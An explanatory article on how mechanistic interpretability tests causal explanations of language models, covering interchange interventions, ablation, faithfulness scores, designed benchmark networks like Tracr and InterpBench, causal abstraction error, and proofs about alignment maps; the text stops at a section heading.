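# Testing causal explanations of language models beyond toy models and simple tasks

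## How an intervention can test an explanation of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). Its developers specify how it learns but not what it learns, so nobody knows in advance what steps the finished model will take to reach an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks inside networks for those steps. Its explanations are causal. For example, the claim that a model adds numbers by "carrying the one" means that some part of the network records the carry and that the answer depends on that record.

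Researchers test such a claim by intervening on the network. They set part of it to a value they choose, let the rest of the computation run, and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Observing the model's answers is not enough, because two different mechanisms can give the same answers. Finding the carry among the network's internal numbers is not enough either, because a network can hold information that plays no causal role in its behaviour (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, *Causal Abstraction*, 2023).

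### Inside the network

Most current language models are *transformers*, which process text in a stack of layers. For every token the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this vector, the *residual stream*, as a running sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

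Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h_0$ encodes the token itself. $\text{Attn}_k$ is the contribution of layer $k$'s attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's. $\text{MLP}_k$ is the contribution of the layer's multilayer perceptron, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

The intermediate numbers a network computes are called *activations*. The network's weights are fixed after training, but it computes new activations for every input. Anyone who has the weights can read and overwrite any activation, which is more control than anyone has over a brain or an economy. Knowing which activations to overwrite is difficult. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so there may be no neuron that represents only "the carry".

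### Two causal models and a map between them

A *structural causal model* consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the values of its direct causes. An *intervention* replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller definition that adds noise terms, which stand for random influences from outside. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues leave probability out because they treat a neural network as deterministic, meaning that the same input always yields the same activations.

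A neural network, with its activations as the variables, and the addition method children learn at school both fit this definition. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same notation for both kinds of system. An explanation of a network can therefore be a second, much smaller causal model, called the *high-level model*, whose variables have names that people understand.

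An *alignment map* connects the two. It assigns a part of the network's activations to each high-level variable, and it translates the values of the one into values of the other. The high-level model is a *causal abstraction* of the network when matching interventions have matching effects:

$$\tau\left(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\right) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\left(\tau(x)\right)$$

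Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the high-level model, $x$ is an input, $I \leftarrow i$ is an intervention that sets the activations $I$ to the value $i$, and $\tau$ is the translation. On the left side, we intervene on the network and translate the result, while on the right side we translate first and then intervene on the high-level model. The two results must be equal.

### One sum, worked through

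A language model receives "The sum of 27 and 64 is" and answers 91. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum to illustrate a hypothesis from *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), that the language model adds as schoolchildren do. In this high-level model, the ones digits give 7 + 4 = 11, so the last digit of the answer is 1. The variable "carry the one" is 1 when the ones digits sum to 10 or more and 0 otherwise, so here it is 1. The tens digits plus the carry give 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, and the answer is 91.

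The second input is 18 + 11. Its ones digits sum to 9, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 29. If we put this carry into the first sum and change nothing else, the last digit is still 1, the tens come to 2 + 6 + 0 = 8, and the high-level model outputs 81. This prediction is useful because 81 is the wrong answer to 27 + 64, so a competent language model would not ordinarily produce it.

To do the same in the network, a researcher runs it on 18 + 11 and saves the activations that the alignment map assigns to the carry. The researcher then runs the network on 27 + 64, replaces those activations with the saved ones, and runs the remaining layers. *Activation patching* is replacing an activation in one run, usually with its value from another run. An *interchange intervention* gives a variable its value from a second input in both the network and the high-level model. Here, 27 + 64 is the *base*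 input and 18 + 11 is the *source*.

If the network now outputs 81, the explanation has passed one test. If it still outputs 91, overwriting that part made no difference to the answer. An output of 29 would suggest that the researcher copied the whole answer along with the carry, which can easily happen when the patch covers an entire vector late in the network.

One trial is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the test over many pairs of inputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. If they agree on 340 pairs out of 400, the IIA is 85%.

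The score should be compared with a baseline. Mueller and colleagues note that when the source is a random sum, the two sums have the same carry about half the time, and the swap should then leave the answer unchanged. A patch that did nothing would match the high-level model on all of those pairs and score about 50%.

### Finding the part to overwrite

A failed trial can mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that the alignment map is wrong. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Two hidden neurons encode the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the network answers "true" when the neurons' values sum to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) produces the values −0.34 and 0.94, which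 give "false", and (1, 1) produces 0.60 and 1.28, which give "true".

Let (0, 1) be the base and (1, 1) the source, and suppose that the first neuron represents the first input. The high-level model predicts "true" after the swap, since both inputs are now 1. But swapping the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still outputs "false". If we undo the rotation before the swap, each coordinate holds one input. When we then swap the first coordinate and restore the rotation, the network outputs "true", so the explanation was right even though the first test contradicted it.

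In a trained network, nobody knows the angle in advance. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, learns it by gradient descent. It holds the network and the high-level model fixed and adjusts only a rotation of the activations, so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates produces the outputs that the high-level model predicts. Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a three-layer network that judges whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched. The best rotation reached an IIA of 100%, compared with 60% for a brute-force search over groups of neurons. However, they measured both scores on training data, and a rotation can have many free parameters. A full rotation of the 768-dimensional vectors in BERT, the language model in their second experiment, has 294,528. They also ran DAS on untrained, random networks, where it could not raise IIA in small networks but could when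 the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

A *sparse autoencoder* is trained on activations alone, with no hypothesis about what they mean. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of features, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. Training minimises $\lVert \text{dec}(\text{enc}(h)) - h \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert \text{enc}(h) \rVert_1$. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises active features, so that only a few are active on any one input. A researcher can then look for a feature that is active on sums with a carry and swap its value between runs. The researcher still has to match features to variables in a separate step. The rebuilt vector also never equals the original exactly, so the features don't describe some of the network's computation.

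### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

Many explanations describe a *circuit* rather than variables. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a task. In one well-known circuit, two attention heads continue a repeated pattern. The first head records the previous token at each position. The second uses those records to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it as the prediction.

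Researchers test a circuit by *ablation*, which removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with another value. *Zero ablation* substitutes zeros. *Mean ablation* substitutes the component's average output over a set of inputs. *Resampling ablation* substitutes the component's output on another input, which is the same operation as activation patching.

The choice of replacement value matters because zero is an arbitrary value for an activation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the argument that both zeros and averages push a network too far from activations it could actually have. Setting activations to zero also removes all the information they carry. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations encode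 the landmark, but also that the sentence is in English and states a fact. Zeroing them can disturb all of this, while patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest constant. However, this patch finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts.

What patching shows also depends on its direction. Putting intact activations into a corrupted run shows whether a component is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, and putting corrupted activations into an intact run shows whether it is *necessary*. If a behaviour needs both A and B, restoring A alone does not bring it back, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, and corrupting A alone does not break it. Real models contain such backup components. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which they restored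 about 70% of the effect that an ablation had removed, so an important component can look unimportant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the evidence for a circuit as strong only when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

To score a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller and colleagues define this *faithfulness* as

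$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a measure of behaviour, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full network, and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated. For the addition example, $m$ could be the model's raw score for 91 minus its raw score for 29. Say that the full network gives $m = 6$. With every activation resampled from 18 + 11, the model favours 29, and $m = -4$. If the candidate circuit gives $m = 4$, then $f = (4 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.8$: the circuit recovers 80% of the gap.

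A higher $f$ is not always better. A circuit that omits a component which works against the right answer might give $m = 7$ and $f = 1.1$, but it would then behave differently from the network it should explain. The score also depends on the ablation. If mean ablation left the empty circuit at 0 and the candidate still at 4, $f$ would fall to 0.67. Mueller and colleagues find that studies often define faithfulness ad hoc, and they also apply the word to IIA. A report that a circuit is "80% faithful" therefore means little unless it gives the formula and the ablation.

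### Is the explanation right, and is the test any good?

Suppose that the carry hypothesis reaches an IIA of 95%. It is tempting to conclude that the explanation is right. But how much the score says about the explanation depends on a separate question: does this test tell right explanations from wrong ones? The strength of the evidence is a ratio,

$$\frac{P(\text{score} \geq 95\% \mid \text{explanation right})}{P(\text{score} \geq 95\% \mid \text{explanation wrong})}$$

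and an experiment on one explanation of one network says nothing about the denominator. If right explanations nearly always reach 95%, and wrong ones reach it four times in five after a long search for an alignment map, the ratio is about 1.25. A pass should then hardly change anyone's mind.

Méloux and colleagues point out that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares only outputs, so an explanation can score perfectly even if its intermediate variables behave wrongly. Sutter and colleagues argue that matching a model's behaviour under intervention is necessary for an explanation to be faithful, but not sufficient. To measure how often a test passes wrong explanations, researchers need cases where they already know the correct explanation, so some of them build systems with known mechanisms.

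### Four ways to stretch the test

A test that works in one setting may fail in another. Researchers developed most of these methods in an easy setting, with small networks, simple tasks, deterministic explanations, and variables with two values. In the first DAS experiments, the high-level variables that aligned perfectly were all true-or-false.

*Larger models* have more components and connections to test. Exact patching needs a separate run for each one, and Mueller and colleagues report that it becomes intractable as models grow. Researchers then use approximations, whose errors add to those of the test itself.

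High-level models are difficult to write down for harder tasks. Nobody has a short causal model of how to draft a contract, for example, whereas the rules of addition are easy to state. Harder tasks also involve more output to explain. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, and behaviour that spans many tokens remains hard to isolate.

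Some *explanations involve chance*. Software usually samples the text that users receive from the language model's probabilities, and a high-level model may also assign probabilities, such as 70% to one answer and 30% to another. In that case, checking whether two outputs are identical doesn't make sense, so researchers have to compare whole distributions and decide how large a difference counts as a failure.

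*Variables with more than two values* make each swap a more demanding test. An intervention can change the carry only from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The sum of the ones digits runs from 0 to 18, which allows 19 × 18 = 342 changes. A part of the network that encodes only whether the sum is large or small could produce the right output for some of these changes and the wrong output for others. An average IIA would not show which changes failed.

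## Tests on systems whose mechanism is known in advance

For an ordinary language model, nobody knows the right explanation independently of the tests. In GPT-2 small, for example, researchers traced by hand a circuit for completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) tested this circuit by replacing each component's activations with those from other inputs. Replacing a component in the circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it, but some outside components had more effect than some inside. The comparison excludes the first layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which changed the answer 99.9% of the time, because the original study had not classified it as inside or outside the circuit. Since a circuit like this can't reliably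 show whether a test gives the right result, researchers have turned to systems whose mechanism is chosen in advance.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program written in RASP into the weights of a transformer. RASP is a language whose operations match what transformer layers can do. The compiler turns *elementwise* operations, which change the value at each position separately, into MLPs. It turns *select-aggregate* operations, which average values from chosen positions, into attention heads.

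One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On the input x, a, c, x it should output 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph: the tokens determine a variable "is x", which determines the fraction.
2. It lists the values each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are.
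3. It translates each variable separately. "Is x" becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table, and the fraction becomes an attention head that averages "is x" over the positions so far.
4. It assigns these blocks to layers so that each one comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, which no other variable may use.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

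The finished residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for "is x" and one for the fraction. The network's mechanism is fully known, so anyone can check an explanation of it against the program.

However, no training process would produce such a network. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of its weights and activations are zero, and that its variables never share directions, whereas variables in trained models do. A method could do well on such a network just by picking out the nonzero weights and activations.

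### Training a network to have a chosen circuit

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained by gradient descent to carry out circuits they had chosen, mostly from Tracr programs. They started from *interchange intervention training*, which trains a network to respond to interchange interventions as a high-level model does. This method never intervenes on the parts of the network that the alignment map leaves out, so those parts can still affect its output. Their stricter version adds a penalty for such effects.

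Write $\mathcal{L}[b; U \leftarrow s]$ for the network's output on a base input $b$ when part $U$ has the activations it would have on a source input $s$, and use the same notation for the high-level model $\mathcal{H}$. The objective is then

$$w_1\, d\big(\mathcal{H}[b; V \leftarrow s],\ \mathcal{L}[b; \Pi(V) \leftarrow s]\big) + w_2\, d\big(y_b,\ \mathcal{L}[b; U \leftarrow s]\big) + w_3\, d\big(y_b,\ \mathcal{L}[b]\big)$$

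where $d$ measures the difference between two outputs and $y_b$ is the correct answer for $b$. For each pair of inputs, training goes as follows:

1. Pick a high-level variable $V$ and swap it in both models, using the components $\Pi(V)$ that the researchers assigned to it. Penalise the network if the two outputs differ.
2. Pick a component $U$ that belongs to no high-level variable and swap it too. Penalise the network if its answer is no longer the correct answer for $b$. This is the *strictness loss*.
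3. Run the network on $b$ without any intervention, and penalise wrong answers.

For the 16 networks in their main evaluation, Gupta and colleagues updated the weights after each of these steps until the network passed every swap in a validation set. For later networks, they summed the three terms, as above, and changed the strictness loss. Swapping unassigned components one at a time had allowed for backup components, so they instead gave each unassigned component a 50% chance of being included in the swap and changed all the chosen ones together.

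Strictly trained networks look much more like ordinarily trained ones than Tracr's do. For the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, Gupta and colleagues compared each network's weight distribution with that of a network trained only on the task. The KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the Tracr network and 0.16 for the strictly trained one. They also ran ACDC, an automatic method for finding circuits, at several thresholds and measured accuracy after ablating everything it left out of the circuit. Across five programs, these accuracies correlated with those of ordinarily trained networks at 0.80 for strict training and 0.57 for Tracr.

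This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a distribution of weights doesn't show where the weights are or what they compute. More importantly, the "natural" networks in this comparison are tiny transformers that each learned a single task, so similarity to them doesn't establish similarity to a language model.

There is also some doubt about whether the networks have the circuits that Gupta and colleagues trained into them. When they swapped activations between inputs, components outside the circuit almost never changed the output, and the most influential one did so 9% of the time. But when they set activations to zero (zero ablation) in a network that compares counts of opening and closing tokens, half of the outside components changed the output at least 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, though they add that many researchers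 consider zero ablation unreliable. The training objective is itself a test that swaps activations between inputs, so it guarantees the circuit only for interventions of that kind.

An answer key that is mostly right can still settle some questions. Earlier comparisons on hand-traced circuits found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components to keep. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). But strict training had left the networks with very small gradients, which may have handicapped methods that depend on gradients, so part of this ranking may be due to how the networks were trained.

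### Ten systems and more than thirty scores

InterpBench tests methods for finding circuits, while Méloux and colleagues tested the scores that researchers use to judge a finished explanation. They used ten systems, most of which are not neural networks: a gas, a population of predators and prey, heat flow in one dimension, heat flow in two dimensions, a magnet, a gene network, a logic circuit, a transistor circuit, the MOS 6502 processor, and a Tracr transformer that ranks numbers. Each system comes with a detailed simulation, a deterministic high-level model that experts accept as its explanation, and an alignment map between the two.

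They then broke each explanation on purpose. The gas simulation tracks 128 interacting particles, and its explanation is the ideal gas law. One broken version has the wrong exponent on temperature, and another keeps the right law but raises the density until the law no longer holds. For the 6502, they compared simulations at the level of transistors, gates and instructions, and broke the match by fixing one bit of a register at 0. For the transformer, the broken explanation ranks the numbers in reverse.

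A good score should be near 0 for valid explanations and clearly higher for broken ones. Méloux and colleagues tried more than thirty scores from four families: those that compare only outputs on ordinary inputs, those that compare how outputs respond to changes in the input, those that check what information the internal states contain, and those that intervene on the system. Scores based on causal abstraction separated valid from broken explanations best. Several information-theoretic scores gave high errors even to valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues chose the pass marks (at most 0.10 for a valid explanation, at least 0.15 for a broken one) using these same results, so the exact success rates are probably somewhat too high.

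### The causal abstraction error

Méloux and colleagues also propose a score of their own, the *causal abstraction error* or CAE:

$$\text{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_{(\mu, \nu)}\Big[D\big(\mathcal{H}_{\nu},\ \tau(\mathcal{L}_{\mu})\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mu$ is an intervention on the detailed system, $\nu$ is the matching intervention on the high-level model, $\tau$ translates the system's resulting state into high-level terms, and $D$ measures how far apart the two results are. The score is the average mismatch over many sampled interventions, some of which set several variables at once.

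The two versions of CAE differ in where the sampling starts. The *top-down* version draws a high-level intervention, such as "set the carry to 1", and then draws one of the low-level settings that the alignment map translates to a carry of 1. The *bottom-up* version draws a low-level setting and translates it into a high-level intervention. If the explanation is perfect, both versions give 0. Otherwise they can differ, because they sample different states.

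Both versions can also test whether the variables that the explanation treats as irrelevant affect the result. They overwrite these variables with random values and leave the high-level model unchanged. If the result shifts, the error rises. The strictness loss in InterpBench trains networks to satisfy much the same condition, that overwriting irrelevant variables should not change the result.

Computing CAE requires more than computing interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which only involves copying activations from one run to another. Top-down CAE requires a map that can supply activations for any chosen value, including values that no available input produces. Such a map is trivial to build for the wires of a logic circuit, but building one for a variable inside a language model may be the hardest part of computing CAE.

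### Six errors that are hard to see

Many of the broken explanations of the ten systems also give wrong outputs on ordinary inputs. Méloux and colleagues therefore built six small cases in which the error appears only under the right intervention, or does not appear in ordinary outputs.

| What is wrong with the explanation | IIA | CAE without the test of irrelevant variables | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
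| It omits a resource that affects the number of prey | missed | missed | caught |
| It omits a backup path to the output | missed | missed | caught |
| It has a wrong intermediate value, which a later step corrects | missed | caught | caught |
| It routes the effect through a variable that has no effect | caught | caught | caught |
| It has a wrong rule for states that no input reaches | caught | caught | caught |
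| It bypasses a variable that does carry the effect | missed | caught | caught |

IIA misses the resource and the backup path because it doesn't intervene on variables outside the alignment map. In the backup case, the output is $m \lor (a \oplus b)$, but the explanation includes only $m$. When $a$ and $b$ are equal, the extra term is 0 and the explanation predicts the output correctly. The error can appear only when an intervention makes $a$ and $b$ differ.

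The wrong intermediate value shows a different weakness of IIA. The system computes $m = 2x$ and then $z = m + 3$. The explanation computes $m = 3x$ and then $z = \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$, so its two mistakes cancel. If we swap in $m$ from a run with $x = 2$, $m$ becomes 4 in the system and 6 in the explanation, but $z$ is 7 in both. IIA compares only the outputs, so it does not detect the mistakes. CAE detects them because it sets $m$ to the same value in both. With $m = 6$, the system gives 9 and the explanation gives 7.

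The results in the last two rows are the opposite of what the definition of IIA implies. In one, the explanation bypasses a variable that carries the effect. The system computes $m = 2x + 1$ and then $y = 1.5m + 0.5$, while the explanation computes $y = 3x + 2$ directly from $x$. If the base has $x = 1$ and the source has $x = 2$, swapping $m$ gives $y = 8$ in the system but leaves $y = 5$ in the explanation, so IIA should detect the error. In the other, the explanation has a wrong rule for states that no input reaches. IIA should miss this error, since a swap between ordinary runs never produces those states. Méloux and colleagues don't explain either result. Both may be due to how they sampled the source runs, so these two rows are poor evidence about IIA in general.

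CAE's perfect record calls for caution for two further reasons. First, the test of irrelevant variables had nothing to check on most of the ten systems, because their alignment maps left no variables over. Most of the evidence for this test comes from the omitted resource and the backup path, which Méloux and colleagues designed to require it. Second, "caught" means that a significance test over 100 runs could distinguish the broken explanation's scores from the valid one's. A researcher studying a language model has one candidate explanation and no valid one to compare it with.

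### How many interventions are enough?

For most systems, about 30 sampled interventions were enough to separate the broken explanation from the valid one almost every time. The gas needed more because its simulation is noisy. With noise in the gene network, top-down CAE needed 25 to 30 interventions and bottom-up CAE needed more. In the case with unreachable states, the random values used to test irrelevant variables sometimes disturbed the valid system too, which narrowed the gap between the scores.

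The number of interventions needed depends on how often an explanation fails, and most of the broken explanations fail often, so 30 is not a general rule. Méloux and colleagues showed this with Tracr programs that rank the numbers in a sequence. The rank of a number is how many of the others are smaller, so (2, 5, 4) has the ranks (0, 2, 1). Their wrong explanation fails only when the first number is the smallest. It then gives that number the highest rank instead of 0, so it predicts (2, 2, 1) for this sequence. In a random sequence of $\ell$ different numbers, the first is the smallest with probability $1/\ell$. They compiled programs for nine sequence lengths from 2 to 15 and measured how many interventions it took to detect the error 95% of the time.

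The expected answer follows from a short calculation. Say that a wrong explanation fails on a fraction $p$ of sampled interventions. The chance that $n$ independent interventions all miss the error is $(1 - p)^n$. To bring this down to 5%, we need

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$. With $p = 1/\ell$, this gives about $3\ell$ interventions.

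Méloux and colleagues give $2.5\ell$ instead. Their appendix plots the measured detection rates for each length but contains no derivation, so the source of the 2.5 is unclear. Part of the gap comes from the approximation, which is poor when $p$ is large. Without it, length 2 needs 4.3 interventions (2.2 per unit of length), length 3 needs 7.4 (2.5 per unit), and length 15 needs 43.4 (2.9 per unit). So 2.5 is right for very short sequences and too low for long ones. At length 15, $2.5\ell$ interventions would catch the error about 92% of the time. Either constant gives straight-line growth, which the measurements also followed closely.

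Méloux and colleagues conclude that the number of interventions needed depends on how rare the error is, not on the network's depth or width. Their calculation supports this, but the experiment alone does not, because longer sequences made both the error rarer and the network larger. A cleaner experiment would enlarge the network while holding $p$ fixed.

The number of random interventions needed to find a flaw in an explanation depends on how rarely the explanation fails, not on the size of the model. Suppose an explanation of a language model is right except on one input in 10,000, where a particular phrase triggers different behaviour. It takes about 30,000 random interventions to have a 95% chance of seeing this even once. By the same formula, if 30 random interventions all agree with the explanation, we can conclude only that it probably fails less than about 10% of the time.

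In practice, the test needs more interventions, because the calculation assumes that a right explanation never fails, and real explanations of language models are approximate. If an explanation already disagrees with the network on 5% of interventions for harmless reasons, we can't conclude anything from one more disagreement. We would have to notice that the rate is slightly too high, and the number of interventions then grows with $1/p^2$. By the usual formula for comparing a rate with a known background, detecting an extra error on 0.1% of interventions takes roughly 500,000 interventions, rather than 3,000.

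If researchers have some idea of what might trigger the exception, they can sample those inputs more often than random sampling would, which raises $p$. Méloux and colleagues suggest adaptive sampling as future work, but it won't help much with an exception that nobody has thought of.

### Wrong hypotheses that pass causal scrubbing

Rare errors are hard to find with any score, but some tests pass explanations that are wrong much of the time. *Causal scrubbing*, a test associated with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the fact that a hypothesis about a network implies that some inputs are interchangeable at a given component. It replaces the component's activations with those from an interchangeable input, and the activations of supposedly unimportant components with those from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should do its task as well as before.

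*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports tests of this method on small computational graphs with known mechanisms. The method often works. For example, one graph adds four digits in a certain order. Of 24 hypotheses about that order, the correct one had an error of 0, and the error grew as the hypotheses departed further from it.

But two wrong hypotheses got perfect scores. In the simpler case, the task is to output the XOR of two bits, and the model outputs the first bit. The hypothesis is that it outputs the second bit. Under this hypothesis the first bit is irrelevant, so causal scrubbing replaces it at random. The model is right half the time both before and after the replacement, so its average error doesn't change and the hypothesis passes.

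In the other case, the model does much better than chance, with an average error of 2 compared with 6 for random labels. It adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is either −1 or 1, and its answer is always 2 too high. The hypothesis wrongly leaves out the last number. When causal scrubbing replaces that number at random, the error stays at 2 half the time, falls to 0 a quarter of the time, and rises to 4 a quarter of the time, so the average is still 2.

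Both hypotheses pass because gains on some inputs cancel losses on others. The post recommends looking at individual inputs instead of the average, and being careful with models that do their task badly. Comparing the model's outputs before and after each replacement would also have revealed both errors, since half of the outputs change. IIA makes this kind of comparison, so it is less vulnerable to cancellation.

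A hypothesis can also pass because it is vague. "This part sorts the list" is true of any sorting algorithm, and causal scrubbing can't distinguish between sorting algorithms if the hypothesis contains no intermediate steps. This is a problem only if the reader takes the hypothesis to mean more than it does. The post doesn't estimate how common any of these situations are in trained networks.

### From designed networks to a trained one

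In all these studies, people wrote the explanations. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI agents can write them. Their results include a rare comparison between designed networks and a trained one. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, describes what each of the 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits does. Because the circuits come from programs, the researchers could trace each component back to the variable it implements. They labelled each component's role with one of five tags and added a short note.

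Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, receives a circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it makes observations, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervention, with up to three attempts. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. They then used three of these models to run it on a 10-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a language model that Meta trained in the ordinary way.

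| Model behind the agent | Role tags correct | Quality of notes (0 to 1) | Tasks identified | Llama components explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | not run |

An agent that always chose the most common tag would score 44%, so the tag scores are less impressive than they look. Identifying the task is also not strong evidence that an agent understood the circuit. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks, using the same Claude model for both. Each identified 77% of the tasks, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31. In four, it never loaded the network and worked only from the examples.

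Gemini wrote the best explanations of the designed circuits and by far the worst of the trained one (last column). It often treated activations that merely correlated with the answer as causes of it. One circuit with 10 components is a small sample, and Khan and colleagues had to work out the right answers for Llama through their own interventions. Still, this is direct evidence that a ranking on designed networks can fail to hold on trained ones.

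Gupta and colleagues argue that InterpBench can rule methods out, because a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network with one task won't give faithful results in a large language model. This is mostly right. A method that fails on an easy case is suspect until someone shows that the failure comes from an oddity of the designed networks, such as their small gradients.

A pass counts for less, because the designers chose a mechanism that has a short description and knew which part of the network stands for which variable. In an ordinary language model, there may be no short description, and researchers have to search for the alignment map. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that CAE does not rule out a contrived map that is complex enough to make a wrong explanation pass.

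## What proofs and counterexamples show about a passed test

The definition of causal abstraction places no limit on the alignment map. Researchers chose rotations for distributed alignment search (DAS) based on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks encode each concept along directions in the space of activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm that solves a task passes as an explanation of any network that solves the same task.

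### A map that works as a lookup table

The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, finite or endless, as all finite texts do.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
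5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

These assumptions are mild for a language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore the rounding of numbers. The third assumption can fail when a model's last layer is too narrow for its vocabulary, though they cite evidence that this rarely happens.

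The proof constructs the map by writing a code for the whole input into every coordinate. This is possible because all inputs have different activations and a real number has unlimited digits. Suppose a test runs the network on 27 + 64 and replaces the value of the coordinate assigned to the carry with its value from 18 + 11. That coordinate now holds the code for 18 + 11, and the others hold the code for 27 + 64. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the map's builder can choose which activations it stands for. The carry algorithm gives 81 after this swap, so the builder picks an unused activation vector for which the network outputs 81. The third assumption guarantees that one exists.

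The builder repeats this for every other combination. All interchange interventions then agree with the algorithm, but only because the builder ran the algorithm beforehand and stored its answers in the map. The same procedure would work for an algorithm that adds by counting up from the first number in steps of one.

Such a map requires perfect knowledge of the network and the algorithm, and Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from a limited number of examples.

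### Learned maps on untrained networks

They therefore trained maps of three kinds: assignments of single neurons, rotations, and reversible neural networks, which can bend the space as well as rotate it. The first task, taken from the original DAS experiments, was to compare two pairs of objects. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fell substantially in the network's third layer with rotations, which seems to show where the network stores its variables, but the fall disappeared with reversible networks. The most complex map even reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights.

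For one algorithm, whose only variable is a copy of the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every map. When trained on 1,000 examples, the reversible network exceeded 99% on those same examples, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55% even on the training data. It was probably too small to store that many answers. So the theorem's claim about "any algorithm" does not hold for maps of a practical size.

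The second task was to complete sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task, but the reversible networks reached near-perfect IIA on untrained models of every size.

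An untrained model violates the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover this result. The result is possible because IIA counts only runs with a swap, and every swap gives the map a chance to change the output. Rotations, by contrast, came close to perfect IIA on the largest model only at the end of training, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. This makes rotations look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues find that intuition appealing but say they can't justify it formally.

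The near-perfect scores also depended on how they split the data. No sentence appeared in both the training set and the test set, but the names did. When they tested with new names, they found no working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the reversible network still gave perfect IIA, and a rotation gave fairly high IIA. They report this difference only in the appendix. In the main text, they mention only that the map failed to generalise, which sounds like a problem for every learned map. The result covers one model on one task, but it suggests that the untrained model's map had memorised names.

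### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

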